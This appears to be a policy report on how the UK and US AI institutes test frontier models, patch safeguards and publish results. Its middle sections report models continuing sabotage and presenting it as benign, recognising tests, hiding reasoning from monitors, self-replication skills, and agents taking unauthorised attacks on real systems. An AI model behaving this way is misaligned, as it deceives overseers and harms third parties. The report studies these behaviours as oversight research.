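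AISI compares models with an average expert, whereas OpenAI set three of these thresholds at roughly the score that only a fifth of experts beat. A model could therefore exceed AISI's baseline but fall short of OpenAI's threshold on the same questions.

OpenAI still claims that Astra lacks the abilities that define the next level, "Critical". A model would reach that level in biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a person. Astra scored below OpenAI's thresholds on all four tests it now uses for this, which ask models to predict, for example, how changes to a protein will affect its function. But OpenAI called these thresholds preliminary. It set them with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that choosing the right score was difficult for three of the four tests.

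AISI's anonymised results are consistent with the companies' growing doubts, but they do not confirm any one model's rating. SecureBio, a nonprofit rather than a government body, ran the outside biology test in Astra's system card. The nonprofit also tested OpenAI's next flagship model for almost three weeks before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological ability. SecureBio has given the public more detail about this model's biological ability than AISI gave about any single model's in its Trends Report.

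### What CAISI has published

CAISI has published even less about what models can do in biology and chemistry. In 2024 the US institute reported how two named models did on questions about ordinary biology. The biology section of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers only safeguards. When CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2 and several other models, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models.

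The test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a long, wrong answer could score as highly as a long, correct one, and the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is more dangerous. CAISI also gave five models a general science exam that includes some biology and chemistry, and all scored between 90% and 96%. Because the scores are so close and the questions mix several subjects, they are weak evidence of a model's ability to help with a weapon.

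The US centre is doing more than this. According to Signature Science (2025), the centre selected the company in October 2025 to develop tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, with orders capped at $3 million. CAISI also lists a chemistry and biology team that runs evaluations to understand the effects on national security.

The published assessments do not show whether US government testers think any American model could help a novice make a weapon, or whether they agree with OpenAI that Astra is below Critical in biology. It is also unclear whether CAISI has replicated AISI's findings on protocols and troubleshooting. Replication would be valuable because so much of the public evidence comes from one institute.

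### Software work

UK AISI groups its software tasks by how long experts estimate a person would need to complete them. It reports that the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour or more rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025. The latter figure is almost certainly out of date, because by the spring of 2026 two models had solved every task of eight hours or more in AISI's hacking tests, which draw on many of the same skills.

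CAISI has more recent results for named models from a private test. Each model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language, and CAISI checks the new program with hidden tests. Claude Mythos Preview scored 80%, GPT-5.5 78%, Claude Opus 4.8 61% and GLM-5.2 42%. CAISI doesn't say how long the work would take a person, so these scores can't be added to AISI's trend.

Developers are more concerned about a model that could speed up AI research. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below its High threshold for this ability. One test used 41 real faults in the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI said was still below its threshold.

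All the results in that part of the system card are OpenAI's own. AISI's software tasks and CAISI's program-rewriting test provide only indirect evidence about the claim, because a model can be good at well-defined programming but unable to choose a promising experiment or interpret an unexpected result.

### The skills needed for self-replication

A model that could copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running would be very hard to shut down. AISI tests the skills this would require with a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench. They cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, starting a copy, and keeping access to the machines it runs on. In one task, an agent has to fool a simple identity check with a fake ID and a matching selfie. In another, it must deploy a copy of itself that can deploy further copies.

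The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on the 11 self-replication evaluations that UK AISI tracks. By the summer of 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. They did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to start copies of themselves and keep them running.

A model has to get through every stage to replicate itself, so an average of 60% across the stages doesn't mean it would succeed six times in ten. Suppose a model succeeded 90%, 80%, 40% and 40% of the time at the four stages. Its average would be about 63%, but if the stages were independent, it would complete all four only about 12% of the time. It would do better if it could retry a failed stage, and worse if someone was watching for attempts at replication.

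UK AISI says even a perfect score on self-replication tests would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself in the real world or would try to do so unprompted. In December 2025, it reported no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate themselves.

### Would models sabotage safety research?

AISI studies models' willingness to misbehave by giving them the opportunity and observing what they do. Its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, reports tests of four Claude models, including pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and worked alone through 297 scenarios. In some scenarios, the research threatened the model's continued operation. Other models graded the transcripts, and people reviewed the suspicious ones.

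AISI found no case of a model starting to sabotage the work unprompted. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also almost never refused to help with safety research, whereas earlier models often did. If each of the 297 scenarios counts as one independent attempt, finding no sabotage gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the sabotage rate. That bound isn't very low for a company whose models carry out thousands of research tasks, and it assumes that the scenarios resemble the real work.

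In a second test, AISI gave each model a history in which it appeared to have begun sabotaging a project. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview presented its work as benign in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A model would rarely inherit such a history in real use, though it could when several models share a project.

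The main difficulty is evaluation awareness, since all four models, when asked, could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use. In separate work, AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite some countermeasures.

AISI has also seen models overstep their limits without being prompted to. During hacking tests in July 2026, it found 19 instances of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 test runs. Some targeted real people and organisations, according to AISI's paper on the incident, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 created an account on a code-sharing site and approached the maintainer of a real project as part of an attempted attack. The attempts failed, and AISI couldn't tell how far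 the model understood that the people were real.

AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to avoid being monitored. Companies watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out. AISI estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told what its written reasoning should contain, Astra complied 93% of the time, up from 48%. OpenAI, which published these results in the system card, agreed that the new model was harder to monitor. AISI had too little time to finish testing Astra as an agent and made no claim about whether the model actually evades monitors.

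The two organisations' findings on Astra's behaviour are harder to reconcile. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. Later that month AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that a target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both findings could be right, because a model that behaves well in everyday programming may still overstep its limits when a task gives it a reason to attack something.

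## Have government findings changed what developers concluded or released?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both fixed safeguards after government testers found weaknesses in them, and both have publicly described the fixes. It is much harder to find a government test that changed a developer's view of what its model could do. Both companies came to regard their models as more dangerous during 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI postponed one release, but neither company links those decisions to a government test in its main public accounts.

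The table compares developers' conclusions with what the institutes are publicly known to have found.

| Model and release | Developer's conclusion | Institute's public findings | When the institute tested | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Not yet dangerous | None | AISI after release | None known |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out significant help with weapons | Weaknesses in safeguards | Before and after release | Repairs and one redesign |
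| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology as a precaution, below High in hacking | Seven attacks on safeguards (AISI), two security flaws (CAISI) | AISI before release, CAISI after | All nine repaired |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Same as for ChatGPT agent | Several ways past the model's refusals, one past every safeguard (AISI) | Before release | Repair under way at release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Dangerous hacking ability | Could take over a small, weakly defended network (AISI) | Before release | None known |
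| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | High in hacking, below Critical | Completed the same simulated attack (AISI) | Unclear | Rating unchanged |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in hacking, High in biology as a precaution | Harder to monitor, more unauthorised attacks in simulations (AISI) | Before and after release | Possibly the wording on monitoring |

Google's 2026 models are missing because AISI's posts up to late October include no test devoted to one.

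### Repairs to safeguards

The fullest record concerns ChatGPT agent, the first model OpenAI released with a High classification in biology. The case for releasing it therefore depended on several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, used a fast filter to pick out conversations about biology, and had a second AI model check whether each answer was safe to show. OpenAI also looked for users to ban.

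AISI first attacked an earlier version of these safeguards on an older model, o3. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses AISI found, and the two repeated this over four rounds. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reports that AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. A universal attack is a method that works on many different harmful requests. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would give AISI the updated system for further testing, but the card includes no retest results.

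A month later OpenAI released GPT-5 with the same monitoring models. Its system card describes several AISI attacks that got past the model's own refusals, but the monitor flagged the answers. One attack got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card.

Private testers also attacked GPT-5's safeguards, and their results give a rough idea of what AISI added. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, spent 80 hours over a week and found no attack that evaded every layer and still produced good answers. OpenAI also hired 19 people with doctorates in biology for ten days, and they reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI thought three of these gave practically useful information and said the monitor would have blocked them. Participants on a public testing platform made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good-quality jailbreaks. OpenAI checked 60 examples and found none that both broke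 its rules and would have escaped the monitor.

The comparison somewhat favors AISI, because its staff had months to work and unusually deep access. Even so, they found a serious weakness that extensive private testing had missed.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, CAISI found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that government findings can lead to fast repairs, but the flaws put users at risk and had no bearing on the model's capabilities.

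In the same account, OpenAI says AISI sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, it changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and further trained some of its filters. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal attack on the whole system then took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

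Anthropic made the largest single change when it fundamentally restructured its safeguards after one attack exposed a whole class of weaknesses. Both institutes tested several versions of its classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and they kept finding weaknesses after release. Anthropic patched some of these individually. In September 2025 it was still working on improvements prompted by a universal jailbreak that the institutes had recently found.

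### How much the repairs amount to

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the UK science department's annual report for 2025 to 2026 (DSIT, 2026), say that AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the department, said in an answer to Parliament in March 2026 that AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities, and that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed them before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

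These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how serious each weakness was or how many shared a cause. The minister's description also fits some cases better than others. OpenAI had not finished repairing one GPT-5 weakness when it published the system card, and CAISI found the two flaws in ChatGPT agent after release.

Most of the detail comes from the two companies, though the institutes support their accounts in general terms. CAISI said the companies had made concrete security improvements as a result of its work, and AISI referred its readers to the companies' posts. A company is also unlikely to invent weaknesses in its own product. The companies are more likely to have omitted some, since describing an unfixed weakness would embarrass them and help attackers.

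The repairs made attacks slower and riskier but didn't stop them. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. Two months later, it announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Releasing GPT-5 with a known weakness

OpenAI made two main arguments that its biological safeguards were good enough to release GPT-5. The first was that users could not cause severe harm while the safeguards were in place. The second was that if dangerous help did get through, OpenAI would detect it before anyone could use it to cause severe harm. AISI's attack on every layer of the safeguards counted directly against the first.

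OpenAI said that anyone developing the attack would have triggered numerous warnings and eventually lost their account. It kept its conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient and released the model while the repair was still under way.

That decision was defensible. OpenAI expected that someone making a biological weapon would need the model's help for weeks or months, giving the company time to notice. AISI had also worked under conditions that no criminal would have. But the warnings come mostly while someone is developing an attack, and a person who obtained a finished one from someone else might trigger far fewer. A banned user can also try to return under another name, a risk OpenAI itself said it had to guard against.

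OpenAI did not report whether AISI thought the release should wait for the repair. AISI takes no responsibility for release decisions, so it may not have offered a view. As far as the public record shows, the finding led OpenAI to change the safeguards but did not change its conclusion about them or the release.

### Why the risk ratings rose

When OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It was worried because its previous models had been close to the threshold, and one more in a series of small improvements might be enough to cross it.

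The evidence in the system card comes from OpenAI's own tests and from private specialists. For instance, SecureBio tested the model on difficult biology tasks, and seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse. The experts thought the model could substantially help people who already had laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skills. OpenAI mentions only attacks on safeguards when it describes the institutes' work on ChatGPT agent before release, so nothing in the card connects the higher rating to a government finding.

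Anthropic's account of its work with the institutes also concerns safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't link the institutes to its decision to add protections to Opus 4. It comes closer to discussing capability when it credits the institutes with "pressure-testing our assumptions" and with identifying where it might need more evidence for its threat models (descriptions of how someone could use a model to cause harm). This suggests that government staff told Anthropic that parts of its reasoning were poorly supported. Anthropic gives no example and doesn't say whether it changed any conclusion in response.

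Astra is the clearest case among these models of a developer delaying a release for safety reasons. OpenAI held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. It based the Critical rating on its own evaluations, including the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system. In another test, using 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

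OpenAI also changed its plans because of an accident. During one of its hacking evaluations, AI agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and delayed a large training run until 28 August.

OpenAI had said early in August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, so their results may have influenced the rating and the delay. But OpenAI's explanation of both, published on 1 September, does not mention any government test. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says AISI's findings help companies make "risk‑aware deployment decisions", but it does not name any of those decisions either.

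### Has an institute publicly contradicted a developer?

The main public accounts of these releases contain no case of an institute reporting that a model had a dangerous ability its developer had said it lacked, or of a government test leading a developer to withdraw a claim that its model lacked an ability. These accounts include OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, both companies' descriptions of their work with the institutes, and the titles and summaries of AISI's posts up to late October 2026. Less prominent documents could still contain such a case.

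CAISI openly disputed a developer's results when it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it concluded that the model was weaker than DeepSeek's scores implied. DeepSeek was also easy to contradict because it had no testing agreement with CAISI to endanger, and anyone could download the model.

AISI's post of 28 September 2026 about Astra is better evidence that an institute will publish unwelcome findings about a partner. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. In one test, OpenAI checked whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. AISI then reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

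AISI's finding makes OpenAI's general conclusion less convincing, though it doesn't refute the company's test result. OpenAI had already qualified that conclusion on 9 September, when it added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The card's change log, last updated on 29 September, doesn't mention AISI's finding. The disagreement was over how the model tends to behave, and OpenAI had already accepted that the model's hacking ability was Critical.

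AISI's measurements of Astra's written and unwritten reasoning may have affected what OpenAI wrote about monitoring the model. OpenAI listed reduced "monitorability" among the most important facts about the release. But its own investigations also suggested that monitorability had fallen, so it might have reached this conclusion without AISI.

### What system cards leave out

OpenAI states in the GPT-5 system card that AISI and CAISI both tested the model's hacking, biological and chemical abilities, as well as its safeguards. The card summarises AISI's findings on safeguards but gives no results from the capability tests and no findings by CAISI.

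OpenAI gave much more detail about private testers in the same card. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy hacking challenges, eight of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. It concluded that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI also published SecureBio's scores on five sets of biology questions, with comparisons to other models and, for some sets, to human experts. Outside readers can compare these results, but not the institutes', with OpenAI's claim that the model was below High in hacking and its decision to treat it as High in biology.

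The card for ChatGPT agent has a similar gap. OpenAI gave both institutes early access to prototypes, but the only specific findings it reports are AISI's seven attacks. It does disclose that the testers used "specific queries provided by OpenAI", so OpenAI decided which dangerous requests to try, though the institutes could choose how to attack the safeguards. This made it easier to tell whether an answer broke the company's rules, but it also made the tests somewhat less independent, because OpenAI's list would probably have omitted any danger the company had overlooked.

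Neither card's passage on government testing gives the length of the tests or the computing budget. OpenAI also doesn't say in its passage whether the institutes agreed with its risk ratings, which readers would most want to know when checking a claim that a model can't do something.

OpenAI keeps a longer internal report on its safeguards and leaves details that could help attackers out of the public version. That is a good reason to withhold the method behind a jailbreak, but a much weaker reason to withhold a hacking score, since OpenAI published Pattern Labs' scores for the same model.

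### Agreement or private disagreement?

The missing results could mean that the institutes agreed with the developers, or that they disagreed and kept it private.

Government testers more likely agreed than disagreed with OpenAI about GPT-5's hacking ability. Pattern Labs' results supported OpenAI's rating, and the main GPT-5 model completed none of the five scenarios in OpenAI's own cyber ranges without hints. AISI's pooled results from the same period also showed models getting stuck early in its simulated network. There was less room for disagreement about biology, because OpenAI was already treating the model as High. An institute could have contradicted OpenAI only by saying that the model was less dangerous or that it had reached Critical.

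The public results for GPT-5.5 are also compatible with OpenAI's rating, because the simulated company had no well-protected systems. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI first reported that the model completed the company attack in two of ten attempts, one fewer than in AISI's May comparison.

Disagreements may be taking place in private, since the institutes have reasons to avoid public ones. AISI depends on developers' goodwill, and an institute that embarrassed a company might get less access to its next model. Anthropic's remark about its assumptions suggests that at least some criticism is private. It is quite possible that a developer has softened or dropped a claim at that stage, before the public saw it. Such a change would be one of the most useful effects a test could have, but it would not appear in a system card.

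How much an outsider can infer from an institute's silence depends on how often the institute would publish a disagreement with a developer. If agreement and disagreement seem equally likely at first, and the institute would publish one disagreement in five, silence should lower the estimated chance of disagreement only from 50% to about 44%. If the institute would never publish a disagreement, silence should not change the estimate.

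The institutes may also have had no opinion to publish. Their 2024 reports gave scores and comparisons but didn't judge whether a model had crossed its developer's threshold. If they did the same with GPT-5, they could have given OpenAI accurate results without accepting or disputing its conclusion. This may well explain much of the silence, particularly in biology, where it is so uncertain whether a model that scores well on a test would really help a novice.

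In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive hacking ability, for use in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. If a developer used the template to set out its claim step by step, an institute could say which steps it accepted and which it disputed without revealing how to carry out an attack.

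## Who sees the results, and what is published?

A test result usually reaches the developer first. It may then go to other parts of government and to the partner institute. Only some results reach the public. Someone can hold a result back at each step, but public documents rarely make clear who.

### From the tester to the developer

Developers need results quickly to fix problems. In 2024 the two institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before release and published joint reports afterwards. A government tester might still withhold some information for security reasons. CAISI's newer agreements allow tests in classified environments, so a company could in principle learn that its model's advice on a weapon was correct without learning how the government knew.

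The developer then writes its own account for the system card. As far as the public documents show, neither institute can make it include a result or correct a summary. OpenAI said that both institutes had tested GPT-5's hacking ability, but it did not publish their findings. The omission may not have been OpenAI's idea, since an institute can ask a company to keep a sensitive result private.

It is harder to tell whether a developer can edit, delay or block an institute's own report. The American agreements are secret. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the administration also did not disclose what controls, if any, it expected to impose in response to test results. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according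 to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In Britain, any confidentiality terms are probably in contracts that the government hasn't published.

### To other agencies and the partner government

In the United States, results can reach other agencies through TRAINS, CAISI's group of national security experts, so officials can act on results that the public never sees. Accounts differ on how much those agencies do. NIST said that their staff may take part in evaluations and give feedback, while *US to evaluate upcoming models* describes TRAINS as the body that evaluates the models, with CAISI overseeing it.

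The two institutes share results when both governments want them to, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI at the White House's request, AISI had no early result to share.

Having two institutes helps the public when one publishes what the other withholds. In the spring of 2026, AISI published a detailed post on GPT-5.5, an American model. Digital Today reports that the model succeeded in 71.4% of attempts at AISI's hardest hacking tasks. It also took under 11 minutes to solve a reverse-engineering problem, which involves working out how a finished program operates. AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours.

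### Five forms of publication

An outsider's ability to check a developer's claim depends heavily on the form in which a result appears.

| Form | Example | Who writes it | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | The 2024 joint reports | The institutes | Scores, methods and many of the limits |
| Post on a named model | AISI on GPT-5.5 | The institute | Main scores and some of the conditions |
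| Anonymised trend | AISI's Trends Report | The institute | General progress, but no single developer's claim |
| Paragraph in a system card | OpenAI on GPT-5 | The developer | Whatever the developer chose to include |
| Nothing | Apparently most of CAISI's evaluations | Nobody | Nothing, and often not even that a test took place |

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and it and its predecessor had published at least five reports on named models. One report covered several DeepSeek models and may account for several evaluations, but a large number of evaluations still had no public report.

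### American reports on Chinese models

On 4 June 2026, NIST's list of the US centre's updates included two reports on tests before release, both the joint reports from 2024. The other model evaluations on the list covered DeepSeek's models. The list is incomplete, since it omits an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, but it suggests that the centre published no full report on an unreleased American model after December 2024. The centre did publish a summary of the weaknesses it had found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products.

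Its detailed public work shifted to Chinese models with open weights.

| Published | Model | Comparison with American models | Censorship results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | Behind in performance, cost, security and adoption | Yes |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind on hacking and software tasks, even against older models | Yes |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind overall | No |
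| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with AISI) | Well behind the strongest models at hacking | No |

The government used the first of these evaluations to promote American products. In CAISI's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. That is a reason to read the series with some suspicion, but CAISI also published findings that did not fit this message. In May 2026, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability on five of seven tests. In July, it reported that publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 when the model was working as an agent.

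The 21-page GLM-5.2 report best shows what a published check can do. CAISI set its own results on general capabilities, including programming, beside the claims of the developer, Z.ai, and commented on the difference. Z.ai had placed the model's programming ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60% on the same test in CAISI's DeepSeek report. Z.ai had reported no test results on hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI could not make a comparison in those areas.

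CAISI has published nothing comparable on an American developer's conclusions about risk. Z.ai was advertising its model's strength, but readers need the same side-by-side comparison to check a company's claim that its model lacks a capability.

CAISI dropped censorship results from its published reports. It had earlier found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, and 7% in English. The administration told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study such agreement and publish evaluations where appropriate. In August, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China asked the commerce secretary whether CAISI would test future models for censorship (Khanna, 2026). CAISI had already left such results out of its 1 May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the change began before officials reportedly restricted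 its reports in June.

### The reported halt of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its model reviews. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Gizmodo's summary of the story, describes the instruction as a pause while the government implemented the president's 2 June executive order on AI and cybersecurity. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

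The Journal, citing unnamed sources, identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the order. Cairncross works in the White House, while CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if the story is right, the power to withhold CAISI's findings lies partly outside that department.

Many later accounts repeat the story without adding much evidence. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, referred to "reports" of the halt in a letter urging Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna cites both the Journal and Transformer. The best separate support is the Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November, which reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about the centre.

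The halt wasn't complete, at least at first. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later. CAISI updated the Kimi K3 page on 12 August, and that assessment appears to be its latest public report on any model. The order may have been aimed mainly at American or unreleased models, which would explain the July reports, since both covered Chinese models that were already available. Officials may instead have made exceptions, or enforced the order more strictly later.

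The GLM-5.2 report also included hacking scores for three American models, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with their system-level safeguards switched off. Outsiders cannot normally repeat such a test, because developers don't sell the models without those safeguards. The scores also help readers assess the critics' argument, which took GPT-5.5's similar performance to Mythos Preview as evidence that Anthropic was exaggerating. On one set of hacking challenges, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 71% and Mythos Preview at 66%, a difference that chance could explain. But on ExploitBench, the browser test, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, a gap far too large to be explained by chance. The two models were therefore similar at some kinds of hacking but not others, and readers could learn this from a government source only because CAISI published the scores.

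The Kimi K3 assessment disclosed less. CAISI reported that the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack on a company, but it did not name the models, and neither institute explained why.

People checking American developers' claims probably lost less information from the halt than the headlines implied, because CAISI had not been publishing full reports on those developers' unreleased models. The halt did remove the comparison scores, and it made a return to the 2024 practice of publishing such reports less likely.

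### A testing framework that the public can't read

The June order also called for a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models. The White House finalised the framework in August. By 10 September it had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government produced 132 pages of records, which the nonprofit shared with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) welcomed the prompt response but said the records revealed very little.

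The government and the nonprofit also reached an agreement in September about producing documents. By early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, had declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Marcus describes the framework as a way of evaluating which models can be released, and accuses the president of regulating AI in secret. The public description of the scheme as voluntary suggests a weaker arrangement. Without the text, outsiders cannot settle the disagreement or see whether the framework specifies who receives a result, how long the government may keep it, or whether a developer may quote it. The government has a good reason to keep a hacking threshold classified if publishing it would reveal what officials fear most, but publishing the rules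 on who may see a result would reveal much less.

### What AISI still publishes

UK AISI has continued to publish throughout this period, including posts on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It has also released some older results after keeping them internal for months. Its 2026 comparison of open and closed models, for example, used internal tests from 2025 to show how the gap between them had changed.

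AISI publishes only some of its results and hasn't said publicly how it chooses them. Most of the detailed hacking results it has published on closed models are for models that their developers had already described as highly capable. For example, Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview was dangerous before AISI's findings supported that claim. A result showing that a company had underestimated its model would be more useful as a check, but the company would have more reason to object to it. AISI's unwelcome post about Astra's behaviour is the closest it has come to publishing such a result.

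Short posts also leave differences between published figures unexplained. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, while Digital Today gives 68.6% in the later comparison with GPT-5.5. AISI may have used a different set of tasks. CAISI's figures also changed. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment a few days later. These differences are small, but outsiders can ask about them only because the institutes published both numbers.

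### How much secrecy is justified?

A detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Publishing test questions also spoils them, because they can end up in the next model's training data. Developers have trade secrets to protect, including details of their safeguards and unannounced models. A company that expects public embarrassment may show testers less or stop cooperating.

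Publishing even a bare result can help attackers. The institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. This warned defenders that a model able to attack small company networks would soon be freely available, but it also let attackers know that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting such attacks.

The main argument for publishing results is that readers otherwise can't tell whether a claim passed a hard test or was never tested well. The Office of Senator Budd also gives a commercial reason, that CAISI's research helps the companies that build models and tests. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. The comparison is fair on accountability, but publishing AI results carries a risk that publishing crash ratings doesn't,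 because a report on hacking might help a criminal choose a model.

These arguments for secrecy apply much more strongly to methods than to scores. CAISI publishes the results of its private programming test but keeps the tasks secret. Five weeks after officials had reportedly stopped its reports amid fears of misuse, it published hacking scores for three American models without explaining how to carry out an attack. Private testers such as Irregular and SecureBio have also published their own results on OpenAI's models. An institute would reveal even less by stating which version it tested, when, with what safeguards and computing budget, and whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusion.

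The worry that companies would stop cooperating is harder to answer, because nobody outside a company knows how it would respond to a damaging report. Delaying publication until after release, or until the company has fixed a weakness, would remove some of the risk. The institutes waited in 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with them after the joint reports appeared. But neither report contradicted the developer.

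## Can the US government dispute or delay a release?

The US government can delay a release. In June 2026 it forced two Anthropic models off the market three days after their launch, and it persuaded OpenAI to offer a new model only to approved customers at first. It did not use a testing agreement in either case, and officials are not known to have published a test result to justify either step.

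Any official can dispute a developer's conclusion, in public or in private, but no published agreement obliges the developer to respond. Changing a release is harder, and officials have to use one of three methods to do it.

| Lever | Who uses it | What it can do | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement | CAISI | Get early access and report weaknesses | No known penalty |
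| Informal request | White House, Commerce Department | Ask for a later or narrower release | No direct penalty, but officials may turn to the law |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Require a licence before foreigners can use a model | The company breaks the law |

The government has other legal powers that affect a developer without stopping a release. For example, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk applied to contractors' work for the military.

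### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. He gave several departments 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for early access to models.

A model that reaches a certain level on the classified test counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets that level after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. The wording seems to let the NSA director also decide whether a particular model has reached it.

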